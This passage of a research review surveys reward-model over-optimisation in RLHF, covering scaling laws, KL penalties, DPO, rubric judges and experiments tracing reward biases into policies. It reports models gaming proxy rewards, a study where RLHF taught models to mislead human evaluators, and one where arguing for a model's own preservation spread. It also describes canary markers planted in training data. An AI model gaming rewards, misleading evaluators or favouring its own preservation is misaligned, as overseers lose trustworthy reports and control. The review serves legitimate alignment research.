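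Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different errors. Independent random noise in the proxy lowers a, but it cannot make gold reward fall when scores are normally distributed. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the preference data, the proxy may learn to reward length. Training then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. On this account, gold reward falls because of a reward bias that was harmless at first.

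### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. The average test loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no formula for this as clean as the one for reward-model size.

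Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. The comparison covers only these two sizes.

True reward peaked and then declined at a much lower KL under best-of-N than under reinforcement learning with PPO. PPO keeps moving away from the reference policy, and some of that movement may not affect either the proxy or the true reward. A safe KL for best-of-N therefore can't be used to set a safe KL for PPO. At equal proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak in true reward.

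Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so the extra proxy reward came from error in the proxy. With the penalty, the policy settled at a lower KL, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

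*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that tuning the penalty strength β did improve PPO's gold reward. The two findings are compatible, because a well-chosen β can stop a policy near its peak gold reward without raising the gold reward it achieves at a given KL divergence.

The curve also predicts the effect of repeated rounds, in which developers collect new preferences and train a new reward model each time. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the gold reward. In the example, where d = 2.72, using two rounds instead of one adds 0.94, and using four instead of three adds 0.39. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and the improvements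 began to level off after about three.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Although DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

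With weak penalties, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and got worse soonest. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

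This is partly because the DPO loss includes no term for responses outside the dataset. For example, if one annotator preferred response A to B, another preferred B to A, and the reference policy gives both the same probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy produces each of them half the time, or produces each 1% of the time and a response nobody has judged the other 98%. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

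Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well a response's length predicts the log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference policies, which acts as the reward in DPO. Length was a better predictor for smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or a tight KL budget. If so, a strong KL penalty would limit the total change in the policy but increase the share due to length. Some of the correlation may arise because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and each token adds a positive amount on average in the policy's own responses.

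A version of DPO that corrects for length still over-optimised, so length was not the only cause of the decline. This version also did worse than standard DPO at low KL. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate, so developers could not have spotted the decline from these training statistics.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

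Gao and colleagues left open how the best KL depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gold gain grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

They derive this from a simplified model. Every possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. A policy can do no better than to choose the best of these. The best of n normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln n). The KL budget imposes a second limit, the ceiling of σ√(2K) that the entropy inequality gives for any policy. Together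 they give

gold gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which ranks them completely in at most M comparisons. A policy that picks the best relevant response within its KL budget gains about σ√(2 × min(K, ln(p√(2M)))). When M is large, this is lower than the limit by a factor of at most about √2, because ln √M is half of ln M. If the labels are noisy, ranking the responses by their share of wins gives the same growth rate.

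The growth is slow. When the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √ln M rises by 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6.

To test the law, the researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any strength of optimisation and fitted four formulas to these values, measuring the fit by R², where 1 is perfect.

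| Proxy, labels and method | R² for √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows more slowly than √M. The evidence for √log M over plain log M is weaker, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. With exact labels, the difference in fit was statistically significant for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

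The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and gave the proxy a single training update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts. The measured benefit of more data combines the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N with N up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats) and a method that approximates the KL-regularised optimum by reweighting sampled responses by exp(proxy reward/β). Neither method trains a policy. PPO used much more KL than best-of-N in the 2022 experiments, so the law may need different constants for reinforcement learning.

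The practical advice is to increase the KL budget in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Because p is unknown for real datasets, the formula can't be used to set an absolute budget, but it does show how much to increase the budget as the data grows. Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

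The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. Its ideal proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the average gold reward. The reversal must therefore come from how real reward models generalise to unfamiliar responses.

The advice also does not account for bias in the labels, which more data does not remove. The 2.3 extra nats are enough to raise a feature's frequency from 10% of responses to 100%. If annotators favour that feature, a reward model trained on the larger dataset will still give it a bonus, and the larger KL budget will let the language model exploit that bonus further.

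### Reasoning judges and rubrics

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold-model design to language models that judge creative writing. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from votes on Reddit stories. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the gold judge's labels and were then used to train policies with DPO on freshly sampled pairs.

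Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But training against the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average advantage at the peak was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of head-to-head comparisons. One reasoning judge was also a more useful source of reward partway through its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than later, when it was 82.3%.

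This adds to the evidence from Razin and colleagues that accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts the result of training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best responses matters most, because optimisation concentrates there. Lamparth and colleagues note that a length bias can distort the size of score differences without changing how responses are ranked, and an accuracy test would not detect this distortion.

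Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the comparison does not show that reasoning itself was harmful. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared some preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a different language model compared the best stories from two of the settings, those from the verdict-only setting won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to even.

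Raychev and colleagues also varied β from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the weakest penalty gave the highest gold score. A short run may not reach the point where over-optimisation begins.

Over-optimisation did appear in longer training runs against rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of them that a judge marks as met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

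Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three frontier models as the gold standard. They measured how often all three models rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

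The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting a point that the answer never stated, and accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. Optimisation increased the number of mistakes, but the mix hardly changed during training or between the two judges.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell without first rising at the checkpoints measured. Between steps 15 and 45 of GRPO training, the logged proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Over the full run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions fell by 43 percentage points. The answers became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007, so quality can fall even when the reported KL is small, although this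 figure may be an average per token.

### People as the gold standard

Recent evidence from human judges is scarcer and less direct. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's messages users would give a heart emoji. They gave this reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested the policies on live users. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger.

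Here the proxy reward and the human measure rose together, so comparing them would show no over-optimisation. But the policies' helpfulness and safety scores fell, and heavy optimisation produced repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they close a conversation, so these endings reflected a real pattern in their behaviour. The problem was the choice of target rather than the reward model's accuracy in predicting it.

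People can also misjudge quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on a reward for correctness. The imperfect reward increased human approval much more, but it also increased the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers. Choosing between the policies by human approval would therefore have selected the one that misled the evaluators.

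### What a single quality curve hides

Different biases in a reward model could produce the same falling gold curve, so the curve alone does not show which bias the policy is exploiting. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run that collapsed because the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy kept apologising. A preference for jargon could have produced the same curve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats over-optimisation as the combined effect of many exploits, so one curve may also reflect several biases.

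A bias can also go unnoticed while the gold score is rising. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge scored stories in pairs and did not penalise repetition across prompts. More generally, the gold score peaks where further gains and losses cancel. If better accuracy has added 1.5 points by then and growing sycophancy has subtracted 0.3, the curve shows a gain of 1.2, and stopping at the peak keeps the sycophancy.

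Mahmoud and colleagues separated some of these effects by having the same panel compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the original policy, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so adding material raised the policy's score. A gold curve based on the rubric alone would have shown an improvement.

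The gold judge's own biases can also change the shape of the curve. If the gold judge takes 10 points off every answer with a bulleted summary, and training raises the share of such answers from 20% to 90%, its average score falls by 7 points even if the answers are otherwise just as good. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in a judge only shifts its scores by a constant, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises, but this assumes that the bias changes every answer's score by the same amount. They accept that the curves alone cannot rule out errors that change with the policy, so they also checked which criteria the training judge wrongly credited, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

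Gold reward averaged over prompts doesn't show which users' answers got worse. A fall of 0.2 points in the average could mean that every user's answers got slightly worse, or that answers to the 5% of users who write in a minority dialect got worse by 4 points. Plotting gold reward separately for each group would distinguish the two cases, unless the gold model shares the proxy's bias against the dialect.

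## Experiments that trace a known reward bias into the policy

Counting a single behaviour before and after training can show which bias a policy has learned, unlike a falling quality curve. A complete test measures a named bias in the reward model, counts how often the behaviour appears in the policy's responses, and repeats the training with a reward model that lacks the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the ideal control, which is to fit one reward model on distorted labels and another on undistorted ones, then compare the policies trained with each.

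Without such a control, a rise may have another cause. For instance, training often makes answers longer, and a longer answer is more likely to contain any given phrase. *BiasReducer* avoids this problem by training pairs of policies with GRPO from the same starting model, with the same prompts, KL penalty and schedule. Only the final layer of the reward model differs. Claude Sonnet 5 checks the responses to 100 held-out prompts for unnecessary length, unsupported confidence and sycophancy. With 100 prompts per run, chance can separate two rates near 50% by up to about 14 percentage points, so this design can miss a moderate change.

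### A keyword bias in two ordinary models

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested whether a reward model that favours the word "AI" makes an ordinary policy use it more often. A language model whose better answers tended to contain the word generated four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a preference pair. Only the preferred response contained "AI" in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%.

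Responses containing "AI" won because they were better answers, not because GPT-4.1 favoured the word itself. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Human annotators who judged 1,000 of the prompts produced a similar skew, 36.1% to 1.3%.

A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word anyway. On 1,000 new pairs with matched content, it scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases, by an average of 0.61 points. If the word alone had decided the labels, the Bradley-Terry gap would have been ln(41.21/0.12), or about 5.8 points. The learned bonus was about a tenth of that, so features that reflect quality probably account for most of the preference.

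For the main test, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 ordinary conversations. They used each fine-tuned model to train a new reward model on the skewed pairs, then ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate against the starting model, the share of responses containing "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. With 500 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 7 to 16 percentage points for Qwen and from just below zero to 8 points for Llama.

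As a control, they checked that the keyword was not already associated with quality in the two starting models. They ran best-of-N with a separate reward model as the gold standard, and the keyword rate fell between N = 4 and N = 16, from 15.6% to 13.4% for Qwen and from 17.6% to 14.8% for Llama. But all four figures are higher than the policies' rates before PPO. If the prompts and sampling settings were the same, choosing the best of four answers by quality raised the keyword rate by about 6 points, more than PPO did in Llama. One possible reason for this increase is that a refusal beginning "As an AI" also counts as containing the keyword.

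The Qwen result is therefore reasonable evidence that a skewed reward model can amplify a bias in an ordinary policy, while the Llama result is weak evidence. A PPO run against a reward model trained on unskewed pairs would separate the effect of the bias from the effect of better answers. The keyword rate tended to rise with the win rate in both models (the correlation across checkpoints was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama), so choosing a checkpoint by win rate would tend to favour a biased one.

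Hahm and colleagues also mixed a small share of skewed pairs into the ordinary HH-RLHF data. When 5% of the pairs were skewed, best-of-N amplified the keyword about as much as with the original skewed dataset, but the effect did not appear at 3%. Such a small share can be enough because a pair provides direct evidence about a word only when one response contains it and the other doesn't. If ordinary pairs rarely differ in their use of "AI", most of the evidence comes from the skewed pairs, which all favour the same direction.

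### When the feature goes with quality

The keyword's frequency rose much more in a policy whose better answers already contained it. PPO and DPO raised it from 19% to nearly 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%.

Hahm and colleagues then varied how closely the word "AI" was tied to quality. When answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised the keyword rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without it were about equally good, the rate did not rise. However, weakening the link to quality also changed the labels. In the equal-quality data, the word appeared only in the rejected response in 9.2% of pairs and only in the preferred response in 5.7%. The reward model therefore probably learned no bonus for the word, and this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the policy's responses from that of the labels.

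A test with four published reward models separates the effect of the word "AI" on the score from the quality of the answers that contain it. On pairs with matched content, all four models usually scored the version without "AI" higher, in 70% to 87% of cases. Best-of-N sampling with these models still selected answers containing "AI" more often, because the policy's answers with the word were better. Skywork-Reward, for example, scored the "AI" version 4.5 points lower on average when the content matched, but among the policy's own responses, those containing the word scored 31 points higher.

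The covariance theorem predicts this. A matched audit isolates the effect of the word itself, but optimisation responds to the whole score difference between the policy's responses that contain the word and those that don't. A feature can therefore still spread after a developer removes the reward model's bias towards it, if the policy's good answers usually have that feature.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with nine other harmful behaviours, such as promoting Tesla or Coca-Cola, making sexist claims and arguing for the model's own preservation. All nine became more common. The researchers had deliberately tied each behaviour to quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates such links.

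### Three reward models built to resist irrelevant features

Hahm and colleagues also tried three methods that should make a reward model less sensitive to irrelevant features. InfoRM limits how much information about a response the reward model can use, so that it keeps mainly what predicts preferences. WARM averages the weights of several reward models trained with different settings. RRM adds training pairs in which a good answer to a different prompt loses, so that features unrelated to the prompt appear in both preferred and rejected responses. They trained reward models with each method on the skewed data, then ran PPO from the policy that already associated the word with quality, whose keyword rate started at 19%.

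| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the "AI" version scored higher | Highest keyword rate under PPO | Highest win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | about 100% | above 90% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

The methods that limited the spread of the keyword also improved quality less. InfoRM favoured the word on matched pairs more often than the ordinary reward model did (87.0% against 76.9%), so a smaller bias probably does not explain why the keyword spread less under InfoRM. It seems more likely that training against InfoRM changed the policy less overall, since its win rate was 64%, a modest gain over the 50% expected with no improvement. Under best-of-N, the keyword rate and win rate rose almost identically with all three reward models.

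The trade-off comes partly from the test itself. The policy's better answers usually contained "AI", so training with a reward model that scored only quality would also have made the word more common. Avoiding this would have required good answers without the word, which the policy rarely produced.

Repeating the whole process had a similar drawback. In each of five rounds, Hahm and colleagues collected new rankings of responses from the best policy so far and retrained the reward model on the enlarged dataset. Because that policy used the keyword in nearly every answer, both responses in most new pairs contained it. The share of pairs in which only the preferred response had the keyword fell from 41% to 17%. By the fifth round, the keyword spread much more slowly, but the win rate also rose more slowly.

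### Demographic bias

The clearest demographic experiments add a bias of known size to the labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a job-recommendation task in which a model chooses between an occupation held mostly by women and one held mostly by men. Each case appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's, with all other information unchanged. They measured the share of recommendations that match the gender stereotype, which is 50% for a model that ignores the name.

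Before any changes, 52% to 58% of the preference labels matched the stereotype, depending on the model that produced them. The researchers flipped each non-matching label with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, then fine-tuned five existing reward models on the resulting labels. Each reward model chose between two candidate answers to each of 2,000 new prompts, and the researchers trained a policy on the chosen answers by supervised fine-tuning. As the flip probability rose, the GPT-OSS 20B policies matched the stereotype substantially more often on new cases. The results for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B were similar.

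Gaebler and colleagues ran two controls. The first used the same procedure with no flipped labels. The second replaced the neural reward model with a weighted sum of scores on 89 written criteria. One criterion measures whether an answer treats people differently because of their gender, but none can directly represent which jobs belong to which stereotype. Policies trained with this weighted sum changed little as the bias in the labels grew, so the supervised fine-tuning did not create the bias by itself.

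The comparison somewhat favours the written criteria, because biased labels made up a smaller share of the data used to weight them. Their weights came from 200 of the altered job pairs and unaltered rankings from three other tasks, while the neural reward models were trained solely on 400 altered pairs. Each setting also had only one training run.

In an earlier experiment, Song (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft language model, with RLHF and concluded that biases in a reward model can pass into the fine-tuned model. The experiment is part of Song's master's thesis at the University of Virginia, *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, which is concerned with demographic parity. Song and colleagues define demographic parity for reward models as equal average scores across groups, where each group has its own prompts.

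That definition makes it hard to predict how much of the bias should reach the policy, because part of the gap may come from an arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores, which does not affect the optimal policy. The Phi-1.5 result supports the general claim that reward bias reaches the policy, but matched prompts, like those of Demir and colleagues, are better for estimating the size of the effect.

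### Length, sycophancy and political lean

Length was the first reward bias that researchers traced closely into the policy. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) finds a strong correlation between the lengths of 4,000 responses and their scores from a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, and reports length bias in PPO as well. In the same month, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that longer outputs accounted for much of the gain in reward across three settings. Training policies with a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's downstream improvement over supervised fine-tuning. This casts doubt on the improvements as well as the reward model, because the evaluations may also have favoured length.

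Length bias persists in more recent training. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against a learned reward model. Its average response on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In a second run they multiplied each reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group),

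where α sets the strength of the correction. The average response stayed almost unchanged at 1,178 tokens, and performance was comparable to that of standard GRPO. Most of the extra length was therefore unnecessary for the gain in performance. The two runs don't show how much of it came from a bias in the reward model, because an explicit penalty would also cancel growth from other causes.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) takes a more direct approach by changing the reward model itself. It trains PPO policies against reward models with different strengths of a term meant to remove spurious correlations. When these reward models ranked 50 responses to each prompt, those with a stronger term ranked shorter responses higher.

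In early experiments by Sharma and colleagues, optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a separate weight to sycophancy to show whether the reward favoured or penalised it. They asked each language model to rank responses according to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The weight was still positive for Gemma's rankings, but it was near zero for Qwen's and negative for GPT-OSS's.

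They then trained policies with different penalties on sycophancy and asked them to rate the same text when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. A stronger penalty reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models but did not eliminate it. The prompts, candidate answers and training settings were the same throughout, so the change in the reward caused the change in behaviour. The effect also appeared on written arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions.

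Gaebler and colleagues used the same method to show that a political preference can pass from the reward to the policy, which earlier audits of political lean had not tested. They increased the reward for conservative arguments and reduced it for liberal ones by the same amount. All three models then gave more conservative answers, as judged by another language model. By varying the weight in both directions, they could shift their models' political lean across a range comparable to that found among existing public models. The experiment does not show how much of the political lean in those public models comes from their reward models.

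### Spread to new topics and other behaviours

A policy may apply a bias to prompts on which it never received a reward. Gaebler and colleagues took the policies trained on biased job recommendations and tested them on 100 pairs of films. In each pair, men had rated one film more favourably and women the other. As the planted bias in the job labels grew, the policies more often recommended the film favoured by the named person's gender. In the political experiment, the shift also extended to seven groups of topics left out of training, including abortion and gun policy.

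These results show one bias spreading to new subjects, but not whether one bias can produce another. Gaebler and colleagues provide some evidence on that question from runs in which they varied the rewards for political lean and helpfulness together. Changing the political reward had little effect on how harmful the answers were. Increasing the helpfulness reward made some models more liberal, particularly Gemma when the political reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. The two behaviours were therefore mostly, but not completely, separate. Political views and judgements about harm overlap in content, so even this modest connection may not appear between less related biases, such as those involving length and gender.

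### Observed shifts and the odds rule

Under the odds rule, ideal training multiplies a feature's odds by exp(b/β), where b is the reward gap and β the penalty strength. In the keyword experiment, b was about 0.61 and β was 0.001, so the predicted factor is e^610 and almost every answer should contain the word. The observed factors were 2.5 for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama. The comparison is rough because the reward gap comes from a reward model trained on the same pairs but starting from a different language model, but no plausible error in the gap could explain such a large difference.

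*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) provides a second comparison. The researchers wanted to detect whether a company had trained on users' private documents. They paired documents containing a hidden marker with feedback that favoured an unusual string in the answer, such as a row of emoji or a made-up signature, so that a model trained on them would learn a recognisable habit. About 1% of the training examples contained the marker. The researchers trained 100 policies on each of two tasks, half with access to the documents and half without, as a control.

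When the marker was present, the reward model scored answers with the string 0.48 points higher on the question-answering task and 0.53 points higher on the meeting-summary task. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log probability of the string by 0.08 nats on the first task and 0.12 nats on the second. The effect was real but small, and many policies trained on the documents were indistinguishable from the controls.

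Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a lossy channel that passes on about 17% to 23% of the reward bias, and consider this consistent with KL regularisation. But the KL penalty cannot explain a loss of that size. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that they used for PPO, the odds rule predicts that the log-odds will shift by 100 times the reward gap, rather than about a fifth of it. This prediction can be compared with their figure because log-odds and log probability change by almost the same amount for a rare string.

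The final column of the table gives the penalty strength at which ideal training would have produced the observed change.

| Experiment | Reward gap | KL coefficient used | Predicted factor on the odds | Observed factor | Penalty strength that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.001 | e^610 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Hahm and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.001 | e^610 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
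| Chen and colleagues, questions | 0.48 | 0.01 (PPO) or 0.04 (GRPO) | e^48 or e^12 | 1.08 | 6.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, meetings | 0.53 | 0.01 (PPO) or 0.04 (GRPO) | e^53 or e^13 | 1.13 | 4.4 |

The simplest explanation is that training stopped long before reaching the optimum. Chen and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data and found no significant difference between PPO and GRPO, although under the odds rule PPO's weaker penalty should produce a shift four times as large. This suggests that the amount of training mattered more than the KL coefficient. In earlier experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the difference in sycophancy also kept growing between 10 and 1,000 steps.

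Rare features are also harder to reinforce, because the policy must sample them first. If 10% of responses contain a word, a group of eight has a 57% chance of including at least one such response. At 0.1%, the chance is below 1%. Chen and colleagues told the model in the training prompts to write the string when the marker was present, which made the string easier to sample. Their test prompts contained the marker but not the instruction, so the habit may still have depended partly on the instruction. When they reduced the marked examples from 1% to 0.1% of the data, the effect almost disappeared.

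GRPO can also change the effective penalty, because its usual division by the group's standard deviation, σ, rescales the reward. If σ stayed constant, the odds rule would become

new odds = old odds × exp(b / (βσ)).

When b and β are both 0.5, the factor is 55 at σ = 0.25, 2.7 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 4. A bias therefore spreads more slowly on prompts where answers differ greatly in quality.

Training can also make a feature more common than the rule predicts. If the rule uses the score gap from a matched audit, it leaves out any link between the feature and response quality. For Skywork-Reward, it would predict that the word "AI" becomes less common, but the word became more common in the policy whose better answers contained it. Using scores for the policy's own responses instead of the audit gap corrects this error.

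The rule also treats each prompt separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. So it predicts that rewarding only job recommendations will leave film recommendations unchanged, but the film recommendations changed too. Sampling can also add to the shift, since GX-Chen and colleagues found that policies often settled on one of two answers even when both had the same reward.

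Training on selected responses can exceed the rule's prediction by the widest margin. Gaebler and colleagues gave their reward models one candidate answer for each job, so the stereotyped answer was always available, however rarely the policy would have written it. If two answers otherwise score the same, a bonus of 0.01 points for the stereotyped one is enough to select it every time. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the same bonus would raise the policy's probability of giving that answer from 50% to only about 52%. Supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers would instead push the policy towards giving the stereotyped answer every time.

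## Experiments that correct the reward or change the penalty

Correcting a biased reward also tests whether the bias causes the policy's behaviour. Researchers need to measure how often the behaviour occurs in policies trained with and without the correction. They also need to measure quality, because a correction that weakens the whole reward reduces good and bad behaviour alike. Most published experiments measure the policy's quality but measure bias only in the reward model.

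### Reward as a resource to share out

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, look for one correction that covers many biases at once. They treat reward as a resource that the reward model allocates among preference pairs. Pair i receives a_i, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The allocation is useful if these gaps fit the annotators' choices, which the Bradley-Terry loss measures, and fair if the gaps are similar in size. One of their fairness measures is based on Jain's index,

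J = (Σ a_i)² / (n Σ a_i²),

where n is the number of pairs. The index is 1 when all gaps are equal, and 0.25 when one pair out of four has the whole reward.

The first method, fairness regularisation, subtracts α × F from the loss, where F is the fairness measure and α its weight. The second, the fairness coefficient, multiplies the loss by F^γ. Because the loss is positive, a positive γ would increase the loss for fairer allocations, so the method works as intended only if γ is negative.

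The paper's motivating example is a difference in score levels between two parts of HH-RLHF. An ordinary reward model gave preferred and rejected responses average scores of −1.39 and −2.26 on the helpfulness part, but −4.15 and −5.23 on the harmlessness part. Ouyang and colleagues argue that training on such scores makes a policy more helpful but neglects harmlessness. However, the two parts contain different prompts, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor Jain's index. The average gaps between preferred and rejected responses are already similar, at 0.87 for helpfulness and 1.08 for harmlessness.

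Both methods brought the two score distributions closer together and barely changed accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 78.1% for the ordinary reward model, 78.4% with regularisation and 77.5% with the coefficient. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a more stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one, the ordinary model tended to score the more stereotypical sentence higher, and both methods reduced the difference.

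The researchers applied the same two terms to the policy through DPO, using DPO's log-ratios as the reward. The table includes R-DPO, a version of DPO with an explicit length correction.

| Starting model and method | Win rate adjusted for length | Raw win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, DPO | 16.71% | 14.23% | 6.46 |
| Llama 3, R-DPO | 20.87% | 11.16% | 6.48 |
| Llama 3, regularisation | 20.48% | 15.74% | 6.70 |
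| Llama 3, coefficient | 21.10% | 16.96% | 6.58 |
| Qwen 2.5, DPO | 18.93% | 13.18% | 6.59 |
| Qwen 2.5, R-DPO | 19.95% | 10.15% | 7.05 |
| Qwen 2.5, regularisation | 21.05% | 15.25% | 7.24 |
| Qwen 2.5, coefficient | 19.72% | 14.53% | 7.00 |

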